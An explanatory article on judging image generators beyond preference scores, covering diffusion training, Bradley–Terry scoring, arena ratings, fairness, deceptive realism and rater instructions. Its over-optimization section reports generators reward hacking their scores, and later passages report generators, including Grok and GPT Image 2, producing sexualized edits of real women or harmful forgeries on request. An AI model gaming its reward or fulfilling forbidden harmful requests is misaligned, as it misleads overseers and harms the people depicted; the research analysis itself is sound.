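# Judging whether an image generator is misaligned, beyond aesthetic preference scores

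## How image generators are trained and scored

An image generator is a model that makes or edits an image from a text instruction, called the prompt, and sometimes from input images as well. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, credit OpenAI's DALL·E as the first to do this well for prompts on almost any subject. Developers constantly have to decide which of two images or two generators is better, and asking people every time is slow and expensive. So they use a model trained on human choices between images to predict how much people will like an image given its prompt. The number it predicts is called a preference score.

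Developers use preference scores to rank image generators and often to train them. An image can score highly and still omit part of the prompt, or lead viewers to mistake an invented scene for a real event. A generator whose individual images score well can still draw every nurse as a woman, comply with requests for harmful images, or give all its users images in much the same style. Whether the score reflects any of these problems depends on how people build and use it.

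### From noise to image

Most image generators that researchers study are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the method. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a captioned image, and the model estimates the noise that was added. The training loss is the squared difference between the estimated and true noise, averaged over many images and noise levels. The task resembles retouching when there is little noise, but when there is a lot, hardly anything of the image survives and the caption becomes the main clue to what it showed.

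To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. Given the prompt, the model estimates the noise as if it covered a picture. The program subtracts part of that estimate and repeats the process with the slightly cleaner result. Clark and colleagues ran 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator from 2022 that works on a compressed version of the image and uses a decoder to turn it into pixels at the end. A technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. At every step, the model makes one estimate with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference by taking (1 + w) times the first estimate minus w times the second. A larger w gives the prompt more influence.

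The same prompt gives different images because each run starts from different noise. A number called the seed fixes that noise, and some seeds lead to better images than others. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran one landscape prompt from several seeds through 40 denoising steps. At each step, they scored the model's prediction of the finished image. Every prediction scored low until about step 15, but after step 30 the scores clearly separated the good runs from the bad ones.

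The noise also determines whatever the prompt leaves open. The prompt "a doctor", for example, specifies neither the doctor's gender nor the room, but the image has to show both. A single image is therefore poor evidence about a generator, and an evaluator needs many prompts and many seeds for each one. The same is true of autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to predicted probabilities.

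### From choices to a score

The raw material of a preference score is a pile of choices. A person sees two images, A and B, that generators made for the same prompt, and picks one. The developer then fits a model r that gives each image a number, in such a way that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

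If the model currently gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4 for the prompt "a red bicycle against a blue door", the formula turns the gap of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that a person will choose A. A gap of zero would give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 would give about 0.88. The model's penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if a rater chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all recorded choices. If 69 raters in 100 prefer A, the penalty is smallest at a gap of ln(69/31), again 0.8, so the fitted gap reflects the share of raters who preferred A.

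The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. This means the scores have no natural zero, and scores from different scoring models cannot be compared directly. The two images in a pair always share a prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the fit unchanged. A 9 for a portrait and a 7 for a diagram are therefore no evidence that the portrait is the better image. Two generators' average scores over the same list of prompts are still comparable, because the constants cancel.

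Whatever the raters were told to look for, each choice records only which image they preferred, not why. If one rater picks A because B has no bicycle and another picks A because it has nicer light, the two records are identical. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, point out that the two images in a pair often differ in style, visible flaws and content all at once, so a model can predict the choices well from looks alone.

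Developers vary some details of this recipe. The annotators for ImageReward ranked between four and nine images per prompt, and a full ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced each image's single score with a bell curve, to allow for raters who err or disagree, and averaged the logistic function over the two images' curves. That raised accuracy by about two percentage points on one test set and by less than one point on three others.

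### The main scores

Of the six scores that recur in the literature, two don't rely on people's choices between images. The LAION aesthetic predictor, from a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, gives an image an aesthetic score from 1 to 10 for how attractive it is, regardless of the prompt. Wu and colleagues trace it to people's ratings of single images, some photographs and some generated. CLIPScore comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned images to place pictures and texts in one numerical space. It measures how close an image is to its prompt in that space and uses no human preferences.

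The other four are true preference scores. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a model that processes images and text together, and learned from 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators over 8,878 prompts. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on roughly 500,000 choices by users of a web application, collected in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. HPSv2 also starts from CLIP and uses 798,090 choices by 57 contractors, covering images from nine generators as well as real photographs. HPSv3 has a much larger base, Qwen2-VL-7B, which is a language model that accepts images. Its dataset holds 1.17 million comparisons, including some against high-quality photographs.

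Ma and colleagues tested how often each score picks the image that people picked, on held-out pairs from four datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Base model | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPDv2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
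| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets behind HPSv2 and HPSv3. Two annotators shown the same ImageReward pair agree only about 65% of the time, so figures in the sixties are better than they look. PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the other on their own kind of data, PickScore by nearly seven points. Surprisingly, the aesthetic predictor matched 76.8% of the human choices on HPDv2 without seeing the prompt, and did better than ImageReward, which does see it. Either people chose mostly on looks, or the better-looking images usually matched the prompt better too, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

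All six remain in use in late 2026, although most date from 2023 or earlier. Su and colleagues examined five of them in November 2026 as the field's widely used scores. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) simulates users by mixing several, including HPSv2 and PickScore. The images used to train these scores are outdated. The second edition of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, but according to *FestDPO* (2026) its images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, which are far less capable than current generators.

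There are also two newer kinds of reward model (the general name for any model whose score people use to select images or train a generator). *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry score to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, cast between April 2025 and June 2026. Training with a score fitted to more votes improved the generator more. It won 54% of comparisons against its pre-training version when the score was fitted to 10,000 votes, and 64% when the score was fitted to the full set.

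The other new kind of scorer is the judge model, a general model that takes in images and text and answers questions about them. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash compares pairs of images on how well they follow the request and how good they look. It compares each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards one position, and an image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

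### Arena rankings

An arena ranking applies the same formula to whole generators. On the website Arena a user types a prompt, sees two images from unnamed generators and votes. Instead of a number for each image, the fit now yields one rating per generator. Arena boards use the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which, by convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) / 400))

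This is the same curve in different units, with one unit of r equal to about 174 Elo points.

In the 4 September 2026 snapshot that Ban and colleagues reproduce, Google's Nano Banana 2 was rated 1261 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro 1258, each with a margin of error of four or five points. The formula predicts that users would choose the Google model 50.4% of the time, which is effectively a tie. FLUX.2-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs, was rated 128 points below Nano Banana 2, which implies that users would still prefer the FLUX image about one time in three. Nano Banana Pro was rated 1232, Ideogram 4 1204 (the highest of the open generators), Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro 1191 and xAI's Grok Imagine 1171.

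The Arena image leaderboard changes quickly. OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 on 9 September, and 字母榜's *GPT Image 2.5来了，OpenAI开始抄Banana的作业* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes its main selling point as repeated, local editing of a picture. By the last week of November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had entered the board with 1296 points, which placed it only eleventh. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena boards, notes that the ratings reflect users' subjective preference and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. On a rival board, Design Arena, models from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series ranked ahead of the Chinese SenseNova U1 Pro, which came sixth, according to EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026).

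Arena votes come from people, so they avoid the errors of a model that imitates human judgments. But an arena rating averages over whatever prompts visitors typed and whatever reasons they had for choosing, so, like the model's scores, it contains no information about any particular kind of image.

### What developers do with a score

Aesthetic scores can influence a generator before its training begins. The LAION predictor, a model of attractiveness, helped filter Stable Diffusion's training data. Aesthetic scores can also influence later scores. To find good photographs for the HPSv3 dataset, Ma and colleagues ran an aesthetic predictor over images from the internet and kept the top tenth in each category, 57,759 in all. HPSv3's standard of quality therefore partly reflects that predictor's ratings.

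The simplest way to use a score with a working generator is to make several images for a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Xu and colleagues kept the best of 64. This leaves the generator unchanged but requires generating 63 extra images for each one kept. The HPSv3 paper uses a more elaborate method. It first finds which of four generators scores best on the prompt, then repeatedly adds noise to the best image and regenerates from it, keeping the top-scoring image in each round.

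Fine-tuning changes the generator. The developer continues its training so that its images score higher on average, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the original:

maximize: average score − β × (divergence of the new generator from the old one)

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the generator close to the original model. Reinforcement learning generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Clark and colleagues instead computed how each small change in the generator's weights would change the score, working backwards through the denoising steps, and reached high aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method. A third method, direct preference optimization, trains the generator on the chosen and rejected images themselves and needs no separate score.

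Another approach adjusts the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A method called DOODL searches for noise that the generator will turn into a high-scoring image. It needs no further training, but it has to repeat the search for every prompt, so each image is slow to generate.

Researchers also use preference scores to report progress. Wu and colleagues published 3,200 prompts in four styles for this purpose. In November 2026, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, still summed up the improvement in a fast generator as a rise from 28.23 to 30.93 on HPSv2. Such a figure is informative as long as the score wasn't used to make the generator, but often it was. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, observe that researchers who train generators with reinforcement learning typically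 measure success with the same family of rewards they trained on, or with benchmarks aimed at the same quality, so the results mostly show whether the training worked as an optimizer.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. This happens because every score is partly wrong, so selecting for a high score also selects for its errors.

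Suppose a score is the sum of an image's real quality and an error, and that the two vary independently across a generator's images for one prompt, following bell curves of equal width. If the best-scoring image of 16 is selected, then on average half of its lead in score comes from quality and half from error. Selection still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score. Fine-tuning is more dangerous because it can lead the generator to produce images unlike any the raters compared, and the error can be larger on those images. When a generator learns to exploit a particular error, researchers call this reward hacking.

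Clark and colleagues trained an image generator on 45 prompts, each the name of an animal, with the LAION aesthetic predictor's score as the only goal. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Optimizing for preference scores trained on far more data has a related effect. In the *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its prompt fidelity, the degree to which an image contains what the prompt describes, by about 14%.

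In their study of composed rewards, Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, or on their own score derived from millions of Arena votes. In both cases the score kept rising, while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. They compared versions saved during training with the original generator. Even the best version from the PickScore run won only 46% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 52% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Ideogram 4 did worse. After training on a preference score plus a reward for legible text, it won 27% or 33% of Gemini-judged comparisons with its original version, depending on the preference score used. Ideogram 4 was the stronger generator to begin with, so it may have had more quality to lose.

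Adding rewards for following the prompt raised FLUX.2-dev's win rate to 64% but did not eliminate the problem. An audit of 205 failures from that version found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had requested, and cinematic photorealism where the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. The researchers then used a judge model to detect both faults during training and canceled any preference reward for an image that showed one. Giving the generator a bonus for avoiding the faults produced a win rate of only 53%, compared with 63% for this veto, because a bonus is another score the generator can exploit. The veto covers only faults that people had already found by looking at the images.

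## Deciding what the images are judged against

Before looking for faults, an evaluator has to decide whose instructions or interests the generator should serve, because that determines what counts as a fault. Suppose a user asks for a photorealistic image of a named politician taking a bribe. A convincing image gives the user what they asked for, but it also makes the politician appear to have committed a crime. Voters who see it may believe it, and if such images become common, people may stop trusting genuine photographs.

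### Whose claims count

Users want an image that matches the prompt and makes sensible choices where the prompt leaves something open. They can also fairly object to over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the provider's own rules allow.

The people depicted have claims even if they have never used a generator. A real person can object to being shown undressed or at the scene of a crime they had no part in, and members of a group can object to how images portray that group. Viewers usually see an image later, without its prompt, and need to know whether it shows a real event. The public has an interest in effects that only appear across millions of images, such as illustrations in which every nurse is a woman.

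*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets out a similar scheme with four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. It counts a system as misaligned if the system disproportionately favors one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. For images, it helps to split "society" into the people depicted, the viewers and the public, because a measure that protects one group may do nothing for another. For example, labeling a nude image as fake informs viewers but does little for the woman depicted.

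The developer is on the list because its interests can conflict with the user's. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training a generator to satisfy general taste may protect the developer's reputation more than it serves the user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that existing work on alignment pays too little attention to the relationship between developer and user.

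Instructions can conflict too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks them in this order: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's other rules, instructions from businesses that build on its models, and requests from users. An evaluator doesn't have to agree with such a ranking to test whether a generator obeys it, but judging the rules themselves requires a standard from outside the company, such as the law.

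### A standard and a unit for each failure

Each failure also needs a unit of measurement, meaning the least an evaluator has to examine in order to detect it.

| Failure | Whose claim | Standard | Unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image does not show what the user asked for | The user | The prompt | An image with its prompt |
| Stereotyped depiction of people | The groups depicted; the public | Chosen proportions, such as equal shares or real-world shares | A set of images for one prompt |
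| Deceptive realism: viewers take a generated image for a record of something that happened | Viewers; any real person shown | What actually happened | A viewer's belief |
| Harmful content | People depicted; viewers; the public | Consent, the law and the provider's rules | One image if the harm is visible in it; otherwise the circumstances of the request |
| Style homogenization: images narrow towards a few looks | Users who want a choice; the public | A chosen range of looks | A set of images, from one generator or several |

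The test for stereotypes needs an underspecified prompt, such as "a doctor", which leaves the person's gender or a similar feature open. If the prompt specifies a male doctor, a hundred images of male doctors are no evidence of bias.

Harmful content is judged both from the image alone and from the image with its prompt, because only some harm is visible in the image itself. Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, labeled an image as hateful only if an annotator could recognize the hate without relying on the prompt. This rule made the labels fairly consistent, but it excludes images that are insulting only when paired with their prompts.

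How much a checker catches depends heavily on what it is given. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, on 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. It flagged 14.6% of them from the image alone and 43.0% when it also had the prompt. Even with the prompt, it wasn't told who made the request or why.

### What a preference score cannot reflect

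In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) write a preference score as R(I, p), where I is the image and p is the prompt. The score depends only on these two inputs, so it cannot reflect anything that can change while they stay the same, such as what the generator's other images look like, whether the person shown consented, or whether the scene ever took place.

Suppose one generator draws a man every time someone asks for "a doctor", and another draws 50 men and 50 women in 100 attempts. Every image from both is excellent and scores 9, so their averages are identical. A better scorer wouldn't find bad images in the first set, because some doctors are men and each picture satisfies the prompt. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) makes this point about training on choices between single images. Such bias occurs in practice, and one widely used generator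 drew only 6 women in 100 images of a doctor.

It might seem that raters who dislike the bias could correct it by choosing images of women more often. They can't, as a little algebra shows. Let q be the share of images that show women, a the average score of those images, and b the average score of the images that show men. Then:

average score = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If images of female and male doctors score equally, the mix of the two has no effect on the average score. If one group scores higher, the average is greatest when every doctor belongs to that group. An average of single-image scores can therefore never rank a balanced set above both extremes, even if every rater wants balance.

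A measure that can favor a mixture has to take several images at once. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, list the groups that ought to appear and count how many of them turn up in a set of k images. If group d appears with probability q_d in each image, and all groups count equally, the expected number is:

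expected coverage = sum over groups of [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

With two groups and sets of ten images, a generator that draws only men covers one group, one that draws women 6% of the time covers 1.46 on average, and one that draws them half the time covers almost exactly 2. With sets of one image, all three cover 1. Onoda and colleagues prove that the measure is constant for sets of one and that equal shares maximize it for any larger set. They also trained a toy model that initially produced its nine possible outputs in very unequal proportions. Training on sets of one left the imbalance unchanged, while training on sets of four or more nearly removed it.

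Preference scores can miss violations of consent and truth. Suppose a woman uploads her own holiday photograph and asks for a version in a swimsuit, and her former partner uploads the same photograph with the same prompt and gets the same image. Any preference score must give the two results the same number, although only the second is an abuse. Likewise, an image of a flooded railway station scores the same on the day of a flood as on a dry day. More training data would not help, because the input doesn't show whether the woman consented or the station flooded.

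None of this rules out learning from human preferences. Li and colleagues apply the same Bradley–Terry formula to whole sets, so that a balanced set of doctors can beat an unbalanced one. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) keeps a preference score for each image and adds a second reward, computed by leaving one image out of the set and checking whether the rest then resemble real images more or less closely. In both methods, the reward depends on more than one image.

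### How optimizing a score can still change the set

Training on a score can change the proportions in a set of images even if the score cannot reflect them. The usual training objective is the average score minus β times the divergence from the original generator. The generator that maximizes this objective produces each image with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β), so a small difference in score can greatly change how often an image appears.

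Suppose the original generator draws male and female doctors equally often, and images of men score 0.2 higher on average but are otherwise alike. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means raters choose the man 55% of the time, a preference few people would notice in a pair of images. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of drawing a man by exp(2), or about 7.4, so 88% of the doctors become men.

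Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but similar shifts occur. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of images to raise their preference scores, using prompts that didn't mention race. With some scores, a classifier then labeled most of the Black people in the images white. So the average score is no evidence that a generator depicts people in balanced proportions, and anyone who trains on such a score should measure those proportions before and after.

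### Disputes over what counts as misalignment

Researchers disagree about how much the word "alignment" should cover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from a narrow definition on which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They discuss hypothetical future systems far more capable than an image generator, though they suggest that the tension they describe may exist in a milder form today. Prasad and colleagues define alignment broadly for image generators, as capturing the user's intent while maintaining safety and fairness.

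The argument for the narrow definition is that ignoring a request and fulfilling a harmful one need different remedies. A generator that ignores instructions needs better training in following them, which may also make it more useful to someone with bad intentions. Zhu and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they sent 11 generators 669 requests for images that would help someone do harm, such as forged records and guides to dangerous actions. On these requests, GPT Image 2 ranks first under the narrow definition and last under a broad one. Although it refused most often, at 5.4%, it matched the prompts best, with 4.64 out of 5, and realized the intended harm most fully, with 4.93. Wan 2.7 Image matched the prompts worst, with 3.73, and produced the least harmful images, with 3.68.

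The case for the broad definition is that the user isn't the only person affected. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that "follow human intentions" gives a system too little guidance once several parties have a stake in what it does. This seems right for image generators, where the person harmed is often not the user. The practical drawback of the broad definition is that a single verdict of "misaligned" could mean that the generator drew four apples instead of three or that it made a forged passport.

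The dispute is sharpest over misuse, as when xAI's Grok made sexualized edits of photographs of real women because users asked for them. Defining alignment as doing "what its designers or users want" gives no answer when the designers forbid what the user requests. OpenAI lists harmful instructions separately from misaligned goals, yet it requires its models to refuse some of those instructions, so a model that complies goes against its designers' wishes. If the provider's rules forbid an image and the generator makes it anyway, the generator is misaligned even in the narrow sense. If the rules allow the image, the generator did what both the provider and the user wanted, and the policy is at fault. Under the broad definition, both cases are misalignment. Whichever term an evaluator prefers, the report should record the request, the rule in force and the result, because these show whether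 the provider has to fix the generator or the rule.

People also disagree about whether a generator is at fault if it mirrors real proportions. If 40% of the doctors in a country are women, a generator that draws women 40% of the time is accurate for that country. But the right figure depends on the country, the year and the kind of doctor, and a prompt rarely specifies any of these. Mirroring also reproduces the effects of whatever kept women out of medicine. Drawing each group equally often avoids the choice of country, but someone has to choose the groups, and the images would misrepresent a profession whose real shares are unequal. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scores for images of people at work tend to follow women's actual share of each occupation in the United States, and they treat this as a defect because the scores are supposed to measure quality. That objection holds even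 if a generator should mirror reality, since a picture of a female engineer is no worse for being statistically unusual.

The choice of target often doesn't change the verdict. The fairness score that Onoda and colleagues use is 1 when the groups have equal shares and 0 when only one group appears. With two groups, a generator that draws women 40% of the time scores 0.8, and one that draws them 6% of the time scores 0.12. The second generator fails against either target. An evaluator can report the raw proportions, compare them with both targets, and argue about the choice only if the verdicts differ.

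### An early broad benchmark and what followed

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tried to cover most of these standards at once in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM). They tested 26 generators on 12 aspects: match with the prompt, image quality, aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias, toxicity, fairness, robustness, multilinguality and efficiency. They used 62 sets of prompts and 25 metrics, and at least five people rated each image in the human evaluations.

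HEIM covers the five failures unevenly. Its measures of match with the prompt, reasoning (including counting and spatial relations) and knowledge all bear on prompt fidelity. Lee and colleagues measured gender and skin-tone bias over sets of images, which is the right unit. For toxicity, they mainly measured how often a generator produced inappropriate images, which can detect nudity but not a lack of consent. They measured originality through watermark detection and ratings of single images, so a generator could score well while giving everyone the same look.

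Deceptive realism isn't on the list. HEIM defines quality as whether images look like real photographs, and it always counts a higher rating as better. This was understandable in 2023, when raters gave real photographs 4.48 out of 5 for photorealism and no generator scored above 3. For a current generator, a high rating could indicate a good product or a convincing fake.

HEIM also reports a separate win rate for each aspect, which is the probability that a generator beats a randomly chosen other generator on that aspect.

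| Generator | Match with the prompt | Aesthetics | Low gender bias | Low toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| minDALL-E | 0.15 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Of the 26 generators, DALL-E 2 was the best at following prompts and among the worst for gender bias, while minDALL-E was nearly the reverse. These are rankings, so minDALL-E's perfect score on gender bias means only that it was less biased than the other 25. A weak generator may also look less biased because the people in its images are hard to make out.

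Later benchmarks have tended to cover part of this list. OneIG-Bench, described in the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), has 1,120 prompts in six tracks: match with the prompt, text rendering, knowledge and reasoning, style, diversity and multilinguality. It adds diversity, which HEIM lacked, but has no track for bias or toxicity. Safety testing has developed separately and has mostly looked for overtly harmful pictures. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) instead tests whether commercial generators will make believable images of false claims, and Zhu and colleagues test for images that are harmful because of what someone can do with them. An evaluator who wants to cover all five failures therefore has to combine several tests.

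### Minimum standards or a weighted sum

An evaluator who runs several tests has to combine the results. A weighted sum multiplies each result by its importance and adds the products. A minimum standard is a level that a generator must reach on one measure, however well it does on the others.

Suppose two generators have the following results out of 100, and the evaluator weights beauty at 0.5, prompt fidelity at 0.3 and refusal of forbidden requests at 0.2.

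| Generator | Beauty | Prompt fidelity | Forbidden requests refused | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 70 | 88.5 |
| B | 80 | 88 | 98 | 86.0 |

Generator A gets the higher total score, although it makes 30 of every 100 forbidden images requested and B makes only two. With these weights, each extra point of beauty makes up for 2.5 points of refusal. Lowering the weight on beauty to 0.4 and raising the weight on refusal to 0.3 puts B ahead, 87.8 to 86.0, but a generator with slightly prettier images than A's could still overtake B. If the evaluator instead requires a refusal rate of at least 95, A fails no matter how beautiful its images are.

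This fits how people usually treat serious wrongs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* observes that we often think people have rights, such as a right to privacy, and don't simply weigh one person's interests against another's. A thousand users' enjoyment of attractive pictures doesn't offset one sexual image of a real child. The root rules in OpenAI's ranking are also minimum standards, since no instruction from a business or a user can override them. The veto that worked better than a bonus in training FLUX.2-dev follows the same principle.

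Single overall grades hide this problem because they act like weighted sums with unstated weights. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that the people who ranked images for HPSv2 prioritized image quality over matching the prompt. In *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026), human raters gave 81 images poor marks (3 or lower) for one specific quality. Q-Align, a model that grades overall quality, gave 36 of those images a 4 or higher.

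The threshold for a minimum standard is partly arbitrary, and a generator just below it may be hardly worse than one just above. A generator can also meet a minimum for refusals by refusing everything, so the evaluator needs a matching minimum for fulfilling harmless requests. Minimums also don't rank the generators that pass. To compare those, the evaluator can keep the remaining measures on separate axes, as Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) do with fairness and prompt fidelity in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*. They discard any setting that another setting beats on one axis without losing on the other, which requires no weights. Most of the generators' default settings could be beaten in this way.

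Another option is to set a minimum on one measure and maximize another. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) makes the images in a set as different from one another as possible while requiring each to reach a certain ImageReward score. This is a sensible use of a preference score, because scoring above the minimum can't compensate for images being too similar.

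Checking whether a generator meets a minimum also takes enough tests. A generator that makes a forbidden image 5% of the time would still pass all 60 tests in about one of every 20 rounds of testing.

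## Choosing human raters and judge models

Every test also needs a grader, a person or model that decides whether each image passed. If the grader overlooks half of all missing objects, every generator appears to omit half as many as it does, and running more tests won't correct the error. Evaluators can hire people, use a ready-made preference score, or write instructions for a judge model. A preference score approximates the ratings of people who were following particular instructions, so it helps to know those instructions.

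### Instructions behind the preference datasets

Of the four main preference datasets, ImageReward had the fullest instructions. Xu and colleagues asked raters to score each image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, for "fidelity", and overall. Fidelity meant correct form, so Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn one horn. Raters also ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, sexual or violent content, and content that causes psychological discomfort or defames a protected group. Then they ranked all the images for the prompt. When the criteria conflicted, correct form and harmlessness usually mattered more than the match with the prompt, though an image that matched clearly better could rank higher if it was only slightly worse otherwise.

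The ImageReward score was trained only on the raters' rankings, but the raters also ticked boxes for problems they noticed. They marked malformed bodies in about 21% of images and marked none as defaming a protected group. The absence of defamation marks is weak evidence that the images were free of stereotypes, because the box was for single images that demean a group or present it as superior or inferior. Raters couldn't use it to record a stereotype that appears only across a set of images.

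For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues told raters to rank a more attractive and better-made image above one that matched the prompt better. Prompt fidelity decided the order only when two images looked about equally good. In their example for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head," the image they rank first has elf ears instead of horns, and the one they rank second is blurry and malformed. So a high HPSv2 score for an image that omits part of the prompt may accurately reflect the raters' instructions.

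*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences through a web application, without giving users rating criteria. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. These users knew what they had hoped to see, which a hired rater has to guess. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for random guessing. Random guessing scored above 50% because a prediction earned half a point when either it or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie. By this scoring, the aesthetic predictor did no better than chance.

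For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues asked raters to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, and warned them, "do not only consider the text and image correlation". In two sample records, the average decision times were 9.6 and 5.7 seconds. If those are typical, raters had little time to check images against the paragraph-long prompts in part of the dataset.

| Dataset | Could it record missing content? | Could it record stereotypes? | Could it record harm? |
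|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Yes, but other criteria usually outranked it | Only if a single image demeaned a group | Yes, if the harm was visible |
| HPDv2 | Mainly as a tie-breaker | No instruction | No instruction |
| Pick-a-Pic | If the user chose on that basis | If the user chose on that basis | If the user chose on that basis, but the application blocked many such prompts |
| HPDv3 | As one quality among several | No instruction | No instruction |

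None of the instructions mentioned deceptive realism or style homogenization. ImageReward's raters even counted a realistic look in an image's favor.

The ImageReward and HPDv2 raters also worked from machine translations of the prompts. Xu and colleagues advised the ImageReward raters to look up unfamiliar words, but let them score an image as a whole without understanding every word. Both datasets are therefore poor evidence of whether an image follows a prompt that depends on an idiom or an artist's name.

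### Disagreement between raters

Raters sometimes disagree because the images are about equally good. On HPDv2's test pairs, raters agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 62% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. The leading generators are now close in quality, so evaluators should expect frequent disagreement. They should also distrust comparisons of graders' accuracy across datasets, since a grader can score higher because the pairs are easier.

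Other disagreement depends on who the raters are. ImageReward's instructions include a question about bare breasts, which are common in some paintings and sculptures but considered inappropriate by many people, "especially in the Chinese cultural environment". Xu and colleagues answered that nudity was acceptable if the prompt called for art, but not if the image showed real people. A team elsewhere might have set a different rule, and a score trained on its labels would have reflected that rule.

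*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi et al., 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset Google researchers built to study differences between raters. They recruited raters from many combinations of age, gender and ethnicity and had them judge how harmful the images for 1,000 prompts were. Perceptions of harm differed significantly between groups, and the differences depended on what the image showed.

The four preference datasets are of little use for this question. Wu and colleagues didn't record which rater made which choice. Ma and colleagues report their raters' age and gender but collected nothing on ethnicity or cultural background. Pick-a-Pic does include user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* used them to fit a personal reward model to each of the 631 users with the most recorded choices. The identifiers are anonymous, though, so they can't show whether differences in taste follow age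 or culture.

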